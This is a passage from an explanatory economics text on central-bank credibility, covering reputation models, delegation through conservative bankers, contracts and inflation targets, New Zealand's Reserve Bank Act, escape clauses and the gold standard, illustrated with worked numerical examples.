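Debortoli and Lakdawala also simulated the period with a Fed that always kept its promises. In the simulation, inflation in the 1970s was lower, but not low enough to avoid the Great Inflation. This does not settle the case against Barro and Gordon, because the model assumes that the Fed aims for the natural level of output. It therefore includes stabilisation bias, the poor response to shocks described earlier, but no inflation bias on average, so it tests a different form of time inconsistency from the one Ireland tested.

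### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

After the pandemic, American inflation rose to its highest rate since the early 1980s, and the Fed did not raise interest rates for more than a year. Thomas Sargent and Noah Williams proposed an explanation in 2025, and QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest*, a lecture in an online economics course, describes and partly reproduces their work. Each quarter, their model of the Fed re-estimates how the economy works and then sets the best interest rate based on those estimates. By 2020, data from recent decades had led the model to estimate that inflation fades quickly and responds little to unemployment, so it also did not raise rates until 2022. When the lecture uses the model's estimates from 2000 instead, the model raises rates above 4% before the real Fed began raising them.

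The Fed's earlier success may have produced those beliefs. When a central bank reacts quickly to every rise in inflation, the rises are short, and a statistician who ignores the bank's reaction will conclude that inflation fades by itself.

The episode shows that a central bank can respond too slowly without any temptation to break its word. Temptation may still have played a part, because the exercise holds the Fed's goals fixed and so could not detect a change in them. Sargent and Williams also acknowledge a rival explanation based on government borrowing and spending.

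### Why the dispute is hard to settle

Doyle and Lam complain in *Is the New Keynesian Explanation of the Great Dis-Inflation Consistent with the Cross Country Data?* that all the main theories broadly fit the American data, so debates often come down to which theory a researcher finds plausible. There was only one great rise and fall in inflation, and each theory depends on something nobody can observe directly, such as the unemployment rate officials wanted or the spare capacity they thought the economy had.

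The evidence is strong enough to reject the simplest claim, that discretion and a rising natural rate of unemployment produced the inflation on their own. It is much harder to tell whether officials kept interest rates low because they misjudged the economy or because they could not face the recession that higher rates would bring, since either would have led to the same interest rates. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the committee would have done with the right figures. At the August 1975 meeting, Gene Leonard of the St. Louis Fed told the others that poor harvests and energy shortages had reduced the economy's capacity, leaving less room for stimulus than they thought. The committee left the interest rate unchanged, but that does not settle the question, because its members may not have believed him.

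## Can reputation replace a binding rule?

A central bank that breaks a promise this year has to deal with the same workers, firms and lenders next year. If they respond by expecting high inflation, the bank is worse off, and the prospect of this might lead it to keep its promises without any law or contract. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how low an inflation rate such a bank could credibly promise.

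### One year of distrust

Their bank minimizes a simpler loss than the one in the earlier example:

loss = (a/2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here, unlike in the earlier formula, *a* measures the harm from inflation and *b* is the benefit from each point of surprise inflation. A bank with discretion chooses inflation of *b/a*, whatever people expect, because at that rate the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit.

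Let a be 1 and b be 10. Discretion then produces 10% inflation and a loss of 50. A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of zero. If people believed a promise of zero inflation and the bank then chose 10%, the loss would be 50 − 100 = −50, which is better still.

Now suppose this interaction between the bank and the public repeats every year. If last year's inflation was what people expected, they believe the rate the bank has announced for this year. Otherwise they expect 10%. So if the bank promises zero inflation and breaks its promise in year 1, people expect 10% in year 2. The bank's best choice is then to create 10% inflation. Since people expected this, they trust the bank again in year 3.

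Each person in this story is only trying to forecast inflation, not to punish the bank, and the forecast of 10% for year 2 turns out to be correct.

The bank compares the temptation with the *enforcement*, which is the extra loss it would suffer next year for breaking its promise, multiplied by the *discount factor* q, the weight between 0 and 1 that the bank gives to costs one year ahead. If the bank promises an inflation rate of π,

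temptation = (a/2) × (b/a − π)²

enforcement = q × (a/2) × [(b/a)² − π²]

The bank keeps its promise if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. For a promise of zero inflation, the temptation is 50 and the enforcement is 50q. Since q is less than 1, the bank would break the promise, and people who know this never believe the promise.

The bank can do better by promising a little inflation. With q at 0.5, the numbers are:

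| Promised inflation | Temptation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 25 |
| 2% | 32 | 24 |
| 3.3% | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the promised inflation rate from zero to 2% removes more than a third of the temptation, because the bank gains less by going up to 10%. It hardly reduces the enforcement, because 2% inflation does little harm, so the bank still has almost as much to lose.

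The lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is the one at which temptation equals enforcement. Setting the two formulas equal and dividing both sides by (a/2)(b/a − π) gives

b/a − π = q × (b/a + π)

and therefore

best enforceable inflation = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

If b/a is 10%, this is about 0.5% when q is 0.9 and 3.3% when q is 0.5. Even the less patient bank gets most of the benefit of commitment, since its loss is about 5.6 a year instead of 50.

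A "year" in this model is how long a bank can profit from surprise inflation before expectations catch up. If wage contracts lasted three years, a bank with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would have a q of about 0.73, and the lowest inflation rate it could credibly promise would be 1.6%. Barro and Gordon also expect q to fall in wartime, when a government cares more about the present, and inflation to rise as a result.

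### How the loss function matters

The loss function is the only reason zero inflation cannot be enforced in this model. In the earlier economy, with losses of 2 from cheating, 4 from zero inflation and 8 from discretion, a bank that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2 now and loses 4 next year. It will keep the promise if 4q is at least 2, so zero inflation is enforceable when q is at least 0.5.

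The difference comes from how much a cheating bank inflates. In Barro and Gordon's model, each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, so the bank chooses 10% whether or not people trust it. In the earlier economy, surprise inflation becomes less useful as unemployment approaches its target, so the bank chooses 1% while people trust it and 2% once they don't.

A promise can therefore be easier to keep when inflation is a more powerful tool. In the earlier variant with losses of 0.8, 4 and 20, cheating would reduce the bank's loss by 3.2 this year and raise it by 16 next year, so the bank would keep its promise with any q of at least 0.2.

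### The last year

Suppose everyone knows that the bank will close after year 10. In year 10 it has no reason to protect its reputation, so it will create 10% inflation, and people will expect this. In year 9 it also has nothing to lose, because people will expect 10% the next year whatever it does. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the bank creates 10% inflation from year 1. Reputation therefore doesn't restrain the bank in this model if everyone knows the last year, however far away it is.

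An uncertain end date weakens reputation less than a known one. If the bank has a 10% chance of closing each year, a discount factor of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.81, and the best enforceable inflation rate rises from 0.5% to about 1%.

Central bankers serve fixed terms, but most care at least a little about what happens afterwards. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, shows that this may be enough for reputation to work. Suppose a governor with a long term has a q of 0.9 while in office but gives the first year after leaving a weight of 0.1, and suppose people would hold a broken promise against the next governor. In Barro and Gordon's model, the lowest inflation rate the governor could promise and keep in the final year is then about 6.8%. Because that promise can be kept, the governor has something to lose by cheating a year earlier, so the lowest rate for that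 year is 3.1%, and for the year before that it is 1%.

### Who decides how long the distrust lasts?

Barro and Gordon assumed one year of distrust for convenience. If people never trusted the bank again after a broken promise, a bank with a q of 0.5 could promise zero inflation instead of 3.3%, because its future losses would add up to 50 (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on). Rogoff shows that a harsher punishment could also work, in which people might expect more than 10% inflation after a broken promise and the bank would have to deliver it for a year before they trusted it again.

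At the other extreme, a bank that could restore its reputation at once would have no reason to keep its word. Suppose it could break a promise in December, apologize, and have people believe its new promise in January. Breaking the promise would then carry no penalty, so people would expect 10% inflation from the start. After a broken promise, everyone would be better off the following year if people trusted the bank again, but if the bank can count on being forgiven, it will break the promise.

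Even if the length of the punishment is fixed, the model allows many outcomes. With one year of distrust and a q of 0.9, any promise between 0.5% and 10% is enforceable. Barro and Gordon assume that the bank announces the best of these and that everyone goes along with it. Rogoff is "extremely uncomfortable" with this, because a government has obvious reasons to make false announcements and people have little reason to listen to them. Nothing in the model explains how millions of people come to agree on what counts as a broken promise and how long to distrust the bank afterwards. He also finds it implausible that people would react as strongly to a small breach as to a huge one.

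Rogoff concluded that these models replace a problem of cooperation with one of coordination, and that it was too soon to say they had much weakened the case for legal limits on monetary policy. This seems right, because the calculation shows that a central bank could keep a promise if people responded to a breach in a certain way, but gives little reason to think they would.

People also find it harder to punish a bank when they cannot see what it did. Rogoff describes a model by Matthew Canzoneri in which the bank must forecast how much money people will want to hold, and nobody else can check the forecast. High inflation may then come from cheating or from an honest mistake. People can keep the bank honest by distrusting it whenever inflation exceeds some threshold, but they will sometimes have to punish it for bad luck, even though they know it did not cheat. This makes permanent distrust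 a much less attractive punishment.

Drawing on work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, Stokey argues that a central bank that can't commit to a policy may do better by fixing its exchange rate than by setting a target for money growth, even if this makes inflation somewhat more variable. Anyone can observe an exchange rate, but people may be unable to observe how fast the bank meant the money supply to grow, so they could mistake an unintended change for a broken promise.

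### Sustainable plans

The same approach works for other policies. In *Sustainable Plans*, Chari and Kehoe (1990) give a general test of which plans a government can keep without commitment, using taxes on savings as their example.

In each period of the model, people decide how much to save, and then the government sets taxes on savings and wages. Under the optimal plan, the government taxes savings just lightly enough for people to save everything they can. But once they have saved, it would like to take all their savings, because this raises money without discouraging work. If people expect this, they save nothing, and the government has to raise all its revenue by taxing wages. This is the worst outcome that can last, since the government can always do at least this well.

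Chari and Kehoe call an outcome sustainable if neither the government nor the public would want to depart from it at any date, given how each responds to the history of past policy. A plan passes their test if people would willingly go along with it and if, at every date,

value of keeping to the plan ≥ value this period of breaking it in the most profitable way + q/(1 − q) × value per period of the worst outcome

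The last term assumes that people never save again after the government breaks its plan. No other believable response would deter the government more, so reputation cannot sustain a plan that fails this test.

The optimal plan passes the test if q is high enough. In Chari and Kehoe's numerical example, a q of about 0.1 is sufficient. But the worst outcome is also sustainable, and in the same example, so is every level of welfare between the worst and the best once q reaches 0.48. The test identifies promises a government could keep without predicting which ones it will keep.

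### When people are unsure whom they are dealing with

In the models discussed so far, everyone knows exactly what the policymaker wants and can do. In reality, people watch a new central banker for signs of character. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) and *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) analyse this situation using methods that David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed to study competition between firms.

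In Barro's version, the policymaker may be tough or weak. A tough policymaker has bound itself to zero inflation, while a weak one has the same goals but cannot bind itself. People can tell which type they face only by watching what it does, and reputation now means the probability they assign to the policymaker being tough.

Suppose a policymaker serves for ten years and people start by thinking there is a 10% chance that it is tough. Discretion again produces 10% inflation, and for simplicity the policymaker gives all ten years equal weight. Barro's equations then give the following path, for as long as inflation stays at zero:

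| Year | Chance that the policymaker is tough | Chance that a weak one keeps inflation at zero this year | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 10% | 78% | 2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 43% | 5% |
| 9 | 25% | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 5% |

A single year of inflation would reveal that the policymaker is weak, and people would expect 10% inflation for the rest of the term. Early on, a weak policymaker imitates a tough one, because inflating would give up the chance of passing for tough later. In year 10 its reputation has no further use, so it inflates. Knowing which year is last therefore no longer rules out low inflation in the earlier years.

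In between, the weak policymaker chooses at random, because people would be wrong if they were sure of either choice. Inflating in year 9 would gain it 50 that year. If people were sure that a weak policymaker would inflate in year 9, zero inflation that year would convince them that the policymaker was tough. They would then expect zero inflation in year 10, and the policymaker could gain 100 by surprising them, so it would wait. If people were instead sure that a weak policymaker would keep inflation at zero in year 9, they would learn nothing from seeing it do so. They would still expect 7.5% inflation in year 10, and waiting would gain the policymaker only 25, so it would inflate in year 9.

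Few people think a central bank decides at random whether to inflate. Rogoff avoids this assumption by allowing many types of policymaker, who differ in how much they would lose by breaking their word. Those with less to lose inflate earlier, and because people don't know how much a policymaker would lose, they are as uncertain as if the choice were random.

Even a small chance that the policymaker is tough has a large effect. If people initially put that chance at 1%, there would be no inflation, or fear of it, for the first three years of the ten-year term. With a 10% chance and a 20-year term, inflation and the fear of it would be absent for the first 16 years. If the initial chance were above 50%, a weak policymaker would avoid inflation until the last year.

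### What a good record proves

In this example, the chance that the policymaker is tough is still 10% after six years of zero inflation, because a weak one would also have kept inflation at zero. Good behaviour is evidence of toughness only when a weak policymaker would probably have behaved worse. Zero inflation in year 9 alone raises the chance from 25% to 50%.

In Barro's model, people do not expect less inflation even after years without any. They become more confident that the policymaker is tough, but they also know that a weak one is more likely to give way as the end approaches. These two effects cancel out. After nine years without inflation, people rightly see an even chance of 10% inflation in the tenth. Barro found this discouraging for anyone who hoped that a good record would lower expectations. He got much the same result with a different loss function.

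From year 8, a tough policymaker delivers zero inflation to people who expect 5%, which may cause a recession. In the example, each of those years is as bad as a year of discretion. People overestimate inflation several years running because they are allowing for the chance that it will be far higher than they expect, though this might look irrational to an observer.

These conclusions depend on details that are hard to check. The length of the good years depends on people's initial beliefs, and Rogoff points out that nobody knows where those beliefs come from. John Vickers showed that if the tough policymaker is one that dislikes inflation more than others do, it may push prices down at the start of its term to prove itself, causing a slump that a weak policymaker would not be willing to copy. People then learn early which type they have, and a weak policymaker may inflate from the first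 year. Rogoff also doubts the ending, because a policymaker that cares about the country should worry about how its behaviour will affect what people expect of its successor. He notes that governments distort policy most before they run for re-election, not in their final terms.

There is some evidence that reputations of this kind matter. King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, find that a model with regime changes and an evolving reputation is consistent with American inflation from 1969 to 2005. Several rival theories also fit that history, so this is only modest support.

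A bad record can mislead people too. *Debt Inflation and Government Reputation* (2024) studies a prudent government that people suspect of being imprudent. If it lowers inflation to prove them wrong, the real interest rate and its debt both rise. When its reputation is poor enough, the harm from the extra debt may outweigh the benefit of a better reputation, and the prudent government then chooses roughly the same inflation and deficits as an imprudent one would.

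## Can the decision be handed to someone who will keep the promise?

Reputation restrains a central bank only if people respond to a broken promise in the right way. A government can instead try *delegation*, which means giving the decision to someone whose goals or incentives differ from its own, so they will not want to break the promise.

### A banker who dislikes inflation

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the economy with a natural rate of 5% and an unemployment target of 3%, such a banker minimizes

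(1 + w) × inflation² + (unemployment − 3)²

where w is the extra weight on inflation. The banker still has discretion, but average inflation falls from 2% to 2/(1 + w). With a w of 3, it is 0.5%. Nobody has to promise anything, because people know the banker's tastes and expect less inflation.

The drawback appears when something unexpected happens after people have set their wages. Suppose an oil shortage will raise unemployment by two points unless the bank acts. The bank can offset part of the rise by creating more inflation than people expected, and it chooses to offset a share equal to 1/(2 + w). A banker who shares society's goals raises inflation from 2% to 3%, and unemployment rises to 6% instead of 7%. A banker with a w of 3 raises inflation only from 0.5% to 0.9%, so unemployment rises to 6.6%.

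The table gives the average loss by society's own standards, when shocks are equally likely to raise or lower unemployment.

| Extra weight on inflation (w) | Average inflation | Share of shock offset | Loss, two-point shocks | Loss, four-point shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1/2 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 1% | 1/3 | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1/5 | 7.0 | 15.1 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0 | 8 | 20 |

With four-point shocks, a central banker who cares only about inflation does more harm than one who gives it no extra weight. Rogoff showed that the ideal central banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

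### A penalty for each point of inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to get low inflation without weakening the central bank's response to economic shocks. In his model, the central banker shares society's goals but has a contract with a penalty, such as a salary cut, proportional to inflation.

In the example, the right penalty is 4 per point of inflation. When inflation is zero and unemployment is 5%, a very small rise in inflation reduces the loss from unemployment at a rate of 4 per point. The penalty cancels this gain, so the banker has no reason to raise inflation above zero, and people expect zero inflation.

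After the oil shortage, unemployment is heading for 7%, and a little inflation now reduces the loss at a rate of 8 per point. That is more than the penalty, so the banker raises inflation to 1%, which holds unemployment to 6%. The contract removes the inflation bias and still lets the bank offset half the shock. The average loss is 6 with two-point shocks and 12 with four-point shocks, lower than in any row of the table. In a year with a favourable two-point shock, prices fall by 1% and the banker earns a bonus of 4, so bonuses and penalties cancel out on average.

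Walsh's result also holds when the bank has information that nobody else can check. Such information was a serious problem for reputation, because people could not tell cheating from an honest mistake. Under the contract they don't need to, because the penalty depends only on actual inflation.

The penalty does require a banker who agrees with society about how bad unemployment is. If the banker has a w of 3, the penalty still brings average inflation to zero, but the bank offsets only a fifth of each shock. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, argues that this is a reason not to let central banks choose their own goals. By Rogoff's reasoning, a conservative banker would like to hand policy to someone even more conservative, who would want to do the same. A banker free to choose the standard for judging the bank would therefore choose one that ignores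 unemployment. Walsh suggests this may help explain why central bankers increasingly asked for mandates concerned only with inflation.

### A target that the bank will miss

Walsh admits that strong financial incentives for central bankers may be hard to introduce. Svensson (1995) showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that an inflation target can have the same effect. The government sets the target below the rate it wants, by the size of the inflation bias.

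In the example, the government wants zero inflation and tells the bank to aim for −2%. The bank then minimizes

(inflation + 2)² + (unemployment − 3)²

Because the bank also wants unemployment below its natural rate, it overshoots its −2% inflation target by two points on average and delivers zero inflation. The target works because (inflation + 2)² equals inflation² + 4 × inflation + 4. The first term is society's own dislike of inflation, the second is Walsh's penalty, and the third is a constant that doesn't affect the bank's decisions.

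This works only if the bank misses its target on average and people expect it to, which a government might find hard to explain. If high unemployment this year also raises unemployment next year, the target has to vary with the state of the economy, and the bank has to be conservative as well.

A target is also riskier than a contract if the government misjudges the banker. If the banker turns out to have a w of 3, a target of −2% produces average inflation of −1.5%, whereas the contract still produces zero. *Incentive Schemes for Central Bankers under Uncertainty* similarly concludes that both arrangements remove the inflation bias, but that uncertainty about the banker's preferences makes inflation vary considerably more under a target.

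Rogoff's conservative banker is still useful alongside contracts and targets. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider wage-setters who learn something about a shock before they sign their wage contracts, so the inflation bias changes from year to year. In the example, if everyone knows in January that unemployment is heading for 7%, the bias that year is four points instead of two. A fixed penalty of 4 removes only two of those points, and a conservative banker reduces the rest.

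### New Zealand's agreement

New Zealand came closest to putting such a contract into law. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which both major parties supported, took effect in February 1990. The act made price stability the objective of monetary policy, whereas the previous law had required the bank to pursue growth, trade, full employment and stable prices.

The finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank published a written agreement that set a target of 0–2% for consumer price inflation and listed events that would excuse a miss, such as a change in sales taxes or a livestock disease. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target and could lose the job for missing it, but was free to decide how to set policy to meet it. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer call this freedom *instrument independence*. The bank had little *goal independence*, because it could not choose the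 target by itself.

Of the reforms that Walsh compares, New Zealand's most resembled a performance contract. It set a clear measure of success, left the central bank free to choose how to achieve it, and punished failure. But dismissal is a cruder punishment than a penalty of 4 per point of inflation, because it is the same whether inflation is 2.5% or 6%. A fixed range can also stop a bank from responding to shocks, which is why the agreement needed a list of accepted reasons for missing the range. In Walsh's simplest model the contract needs no such list, though he doubts this would hold in a more realistic one.

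The Act did not immediately make people expect low inflation. In the Reserve Bank's surveys, expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had. A test by Svensson rejected the target's credibility until mid-1992, by which time inflation had been inside the range for more than six months. On this evidence, the bank earned its credibility by meeting the target.

Michael Hutchison offered a more favourable reading. He found that the gap between the public's expectations and the bank's own forecasts narrowed after the Act. Inflation fell much faster than the bank forecast, so people who expected too much inflation may have believed the bank and shared its mistake. Even so, the Act may have caused only part of the improvement, because a country that passes such a law has probably already decided it wants low inflation.

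By early 1995, the bank was forecasting consumer price inflation above 3% for the year, but it estimated that "underlying" inflation would peak at 1.9%, just inside the range. Walsh took this as a sign that a bank could get around the Act's careful provisions by redefining the measure. The same problem weakens any contract based on a number that the person under contract helps to calculate.

### Who holds the government to the contract?

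Bennett McCallum, who thought that a central bank could simply choose not to inflate, also objected to delegation. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) and again in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, he argued that delegation moves the problem from the bank to the government without solving it, because if no central bank can be trusted to keep a promise, neither can the government that is supposed to enforce the bank's contract.

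The example supports him. Suppose people expect the government to enforce the penalty of 4 per point, so they set wages for zero inflation. The government then gains as much by waiving the penalty as a bank without a contract would gain by breaking its promise. People foresee the waiver and expect 2% inflation, so the contract achieves nothing. Replacing a conservative banker with a softer one after people have set wages would have the same effect. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff add that the government could leave the contract in place and secretly compensate the banker for the penalty.

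Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, asked what happens if the government can change the contract only at a cost. In his model, the government announces a penalty, people set wages, and the government may then revise the penalty before the bank acts. Large revisions cost disproportionately more than small ones. If C is the cost of abolishing a penalty of 4 per point, halving the penalty costs a quarter of C, and Jensen's equations give

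inflation = 2/(1 + C)

When C is 4, inflation is 0.4%. The government announces a penalty of 4.8 per point, everyone expects it to cut the penalty to 3.2, and it does. Inflation reaches zero only if C is infinite, meaning the government cares only about the cost of changing the contract.

More surprisingly, Jensen finds that this cost makes it harder for reputation to work. If a broken promise leads to one year of distrust, delegation raises the discount factor needed to sustain zero inflation from 0.5 to (1 + C)/(2 + C), or 0.83 when C is 4. The cost reduces the temptation to break the promise from 2 to about 0.7. But it reduces the loss from a year of distrust much more, from 4 to 0.8, because the contract still keeps inflation fairly low when people distrust the government.

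This argument against delegation is weaker than it may seem, because if reputation fails altogether, the contract still cuts the yearly loss from 8 to 4.8, which includes the loss from revising the contract.

### Why an institution can be harder to change than a policy

A central bank can change an interest rate in an afternoon. A government may need a public announcement, a vote in parliament or even a supermajority to change the bank's legal objective. Walsh uses this difference to explain why a government that can't commit to low inflation might still be able to commit to a contract.

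The contract can work even if the government can repeal it, as long as repeal is slow. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied to McCallum that repeal needs to be difficult only for as long as existing wage contracts last. If people set wages every January and repeal takes 18 months, they will know about it before they next set wages and will ask for enough to cover 2% inflation. The government would get the inflation without the jobs, so it has no reason to start the repeal. Jensen's model rules this out by assuming that the government can always revise the penalty after people have set their wages, an assumption he himself discussed as a weakness.

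A law fixing inflation at zero could be just as slow to repeal, but unlike delegation, it would stop the bank from responding to shocks. With two-point shocks, the average loss would be 8 under the law and 6 under Walsh's contract. A government would also have more reason to repeal the law in a bad year, whereas a bank with a contract would already be acting to reduce unemployment.

Other economists replied that a change of contract is easier to see than a change of policy. People may be unable to tell why inflation rose, but they will notice if parliament rewrites the central bank's mandate, and fear of losing their trust may deter the government. Jensen answered that delegation helps in these models only because they assume that governments cannot change the terms in secret. His objection has more force against private assurances to a governor than against a statute, which a government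 can hardly change in secret.

The banker may also have a reputation to protect. In Rotondi (2000), *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, a reply to Jensen's paper of the same title, the bank announces its own inflation target and promises to meet it whatever the government does. If the bank cares enough about its reputation, the government gains little by waiving the penalty, because the bank will keep inflation low anyway. The cost of changing the arrangement then has to be fairly high, but it need not be infinite. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* also disputes Jensen's conclusion, and describes incentive schemes that would allow zero inflation in economies too impatient to sustain it otherwise.

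Stokey argues for rules that are hard to change, using a model in which far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. People cannot be sure which kind will be in office, so far-sighted governments have to distort their policies to make up for what short-sighted ones might do. If short-sighted governments are likely enough, a simple rule can make the country better off, because it restrains them a great deal and far-sighted ones only a little.

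The protection delegation gives therefore depends on who has to agree to undo it. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992 without passing a law, so the government could have replaced the target by announcing a new one. In New Zealand, the minister could change the target with the governor's agreement, but had to do so in public. The European Central Bank's statutes are part of a treaty, which no single government can rewrite.

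The European Central Bank was also the hardest of the three to hold to account. Its board members were to serve nonrenewable eight-year terms, and the treaty did not define the price stability they were supposed to deliver. Walsh warned that an independent bank that always focuses only on prices is likely to lose its independence, because elected governments answer to voters and can fairly claim some influence over monetary policy.

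## When should a rule allow exceptions?

Suppose a law requires zero inflation every year, and then a war or a financial collapse makes it very harmful to keep. Parliament will probably suspend the law, and people who expect this will doubt it long before any emergency. The law could instead allow inflation "in exceptional circumstances", but a central bank that wants lower unemployment will call many ordinary years exceptional.

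More careful drafting only partly solves this. Rogoff notes in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that nobody writing a monetary law in 1960 would have known how the central bank should respond to an oil shock. A vague clause for unforeseen events invites abuse, while a long list of specific exceptions makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the bank is obeying the law. Even a wartime exception raises the questions of what counts as a war and how much money should circulate afterwards.

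### Putting a price on exceptions

A rule can also allow exceptions for any reason but attach a penalty to them. In 1992, Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints a conservative central banker and can override the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty.

The earlier banker, who puts an extra weight of 3 on inflation, offsets only a fifth of any shock. Suppose overriding the banker adds 4.5 to the government's loss, and large shocks are so rare that people still expect inflation of about 0.5%. If a shock adds less than 2.5 points to unemployment, an override would increase the government's total loss, so the banker can ignore the government.

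Suppose a shock adds 5.5 points to unemployment. Left alone, the banker would choose 1.6% inflation, with unemployment at 9.4%. The government would prefer 4% inflation and 7% unemployment, and would accept a loss of 4.5 to get them. The banker therefore raises inflation to 2.5%, which lowers unemployment to 8.5% and is just enough that an override is no longer worthwhile. The government's power to override changes what the banker does in a severe slump, even though the government never uses it.

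*Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) applies the same idea to a rule. The central bank follows a simple rule that anyone can check, but may depart from it if it accepts a fixed penalty, such as smaller bonuses or "endless Congressional testimony". The exceptions are meant for wars, market panics and other events too rare for anyone to work out the right response in advance.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 5% and the bank's target is 3%, as before. In nine years out of ten there is no shock. In the tenth, a shock raises or lowers unemployment by six points, with equal probability. The rule is zero inflation, and the penalty for departing from it is 5.

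| Policy | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation every year | 0% | 7.6 |
| Discretion every year | 2% | 9.8 |
| Zero inflation except in years with a shock | 0.1% | 6.0 |

As in Flood and Isard, the penalty in the table counts as a loss to the bank but not to society. In an ordinary year, the bank would gain about 2 by breaking the rule, so it keeps the rule. In a year with a shock, it would gain at least 7, so it breaks the rule and accepts the penalty. Even in those years, inflation averages only about 1%, because people set their wages expecting almost none.

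Flood and Isard find that a rigid rule does better if shocks are small or the bank has a lot to gain from surprise inflation. They also prefer a central banker who shares society's goals to a conservative one, since the rule already covers ordinary years.

### Earning the exception in calm years

Barro and Gordon also studied rules that depend on circumstances. In their model of reputation, surprise inflation is worth more in some years, such as wartime, than in others. Suppose the benefit from each point of surprise inflation is 8 in four years out of five and 18 in the rest, so the average is still 10. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be.

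If a bank could bind itself, its best rule would be −2% inflation in calm years and 8% in emergencies. People would then expect zero inflation, the average over all years.

The bank lets prices fall by 2% in calm years so that people keep expecting zero inflation on average. Because people expected zero, the fall may cause a recession, which the bank could avoid by choosing zero instead. But if it always did this, people would expect 1.6% inflation on average, and 8% in an emergency would surprise them by only 6.4 points. The average gain over a policy of constant zero inflation would fall from 8 to 6.4. Barro and Gordon call the calm-year policy an investment in credibility, which the bank makes when doing so does little harm and uses when credibility matters most.

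Reputation can almost enforce this rule. If a broken promise leads to one year of distrust and the discount factor is 0.9, the bank can credibly promise −1.5% in calm years and 8.5% in emergencies. But the model assumes that people learn afterwards which years were emergencies. If they had to rely on the bank's word, the bank would claim an emergency every year.

### The gold standard's exception for war

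Under the gold standard, a country fixed the price of gold in its own currency and promised to exchange paper money for gold at that price. This limited how much money it could print. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, Bordo and Kydland (1992) argue that the leading countries understood this promise to have an exception. In a major war, a government could stop paying out gold, print money and borrow, as long as it returned to the old price some time after the war. Wartime lenders could then expect repayment in money that had regained its value, so they accepted lower interest rates.

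Britain had fixed its gold price in 1717. In February 1797, when France was threatening to invade and depositors were running on country banks, the Bank of England stopped redeeming its notes for gold. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted 24 years. Parliament argued about who was to blame for the falling pound, but for most of that time there was little discussion of abandoning gold or returning to it at a lower value. Britain went back to the old price in 1821, despite protests from farmers and Birmingham manufacturers hurt by falling prices.

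Britain suspended the gold standard again in 1914 and returned at the old price in 1925, after another painful deflation. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the return in 1821 may have helped Britain finance more of the First World War by borrowing and printing money. If so, Britain was still benefiting from the investment that Barro and Gordon describe almost a century after making it.

Lenders could trust this exception because they could see whether there was a war, governments could not easily invent one, and Britain had returned to the old price before. Italy met these conditions less well. It left gold in 1866 to pay for a war with Austria, but large budget deficits helped keep it off gold until 1883. During those years, Italy paid over two percentage points more interest than France on its long-term debt. The difference was close to zero while Italy was on gold from 1884 to 1894.

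Fischer doubts that the gold standard was a rule, because countries sometimes left and returned at their own discretion. He still thinks it came closer to being a rule than the monetary systems that followed.

*The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* points out that the promise to return is also time-inconsistent. Once the war is over and the government has spent the money, returning to the old price means a damaging deflation. Bordo and Kydland explain that governments returned anyway because they wanted to be able to borrow cheaply in the next war. This wasn't always enough to make them keep the old price. France returned to gold in 1928 at a small fraction of the franc's old value, and Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar in peacetime in 1933 to raise prices.

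### When an exit invites an attack

With a penalty of 5 for breaking its rule, the bank keeps the rule in ordinary years if people expect almost no inflation. But if people expect 2%, zero inflation means high unemployment. Breaking the rule would then gain the bank about 8, which is more than the penalty, so it would break the rule and create the inflation people expected. The average loss in this case, which the table doesn't show, would be 10.3, worse than with a rigid rule or no rule at all. A penalty of 10 would prevent this, but the bank would then no longer respond to favourable shocks.

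Maurice Obstfeld described this danger for exchange rates in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991). A government that fixes its exchange rate but can change it at a political cost may end up much worse off than one that can never change it. This can happen even if the government never devalues, because fear of devaluation is enough to keep interest rates and unemployment high. The 1996 version adds that a shift from one set of expectations to another may look like a sudden speculative attack.

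By then Europe had been through such attacks. Members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) kept their currencies close to agreed values, which they could change by negotiation. In September 1992, after speculators had sold huge quantities of pounds and lire, Britain and Italy left the system within a day of each other. In older theories, currency crises happened because governments printed money to cover their deficits, but most of the countries in this crisis were unlikely to do that, according to a Macmillan textbook.

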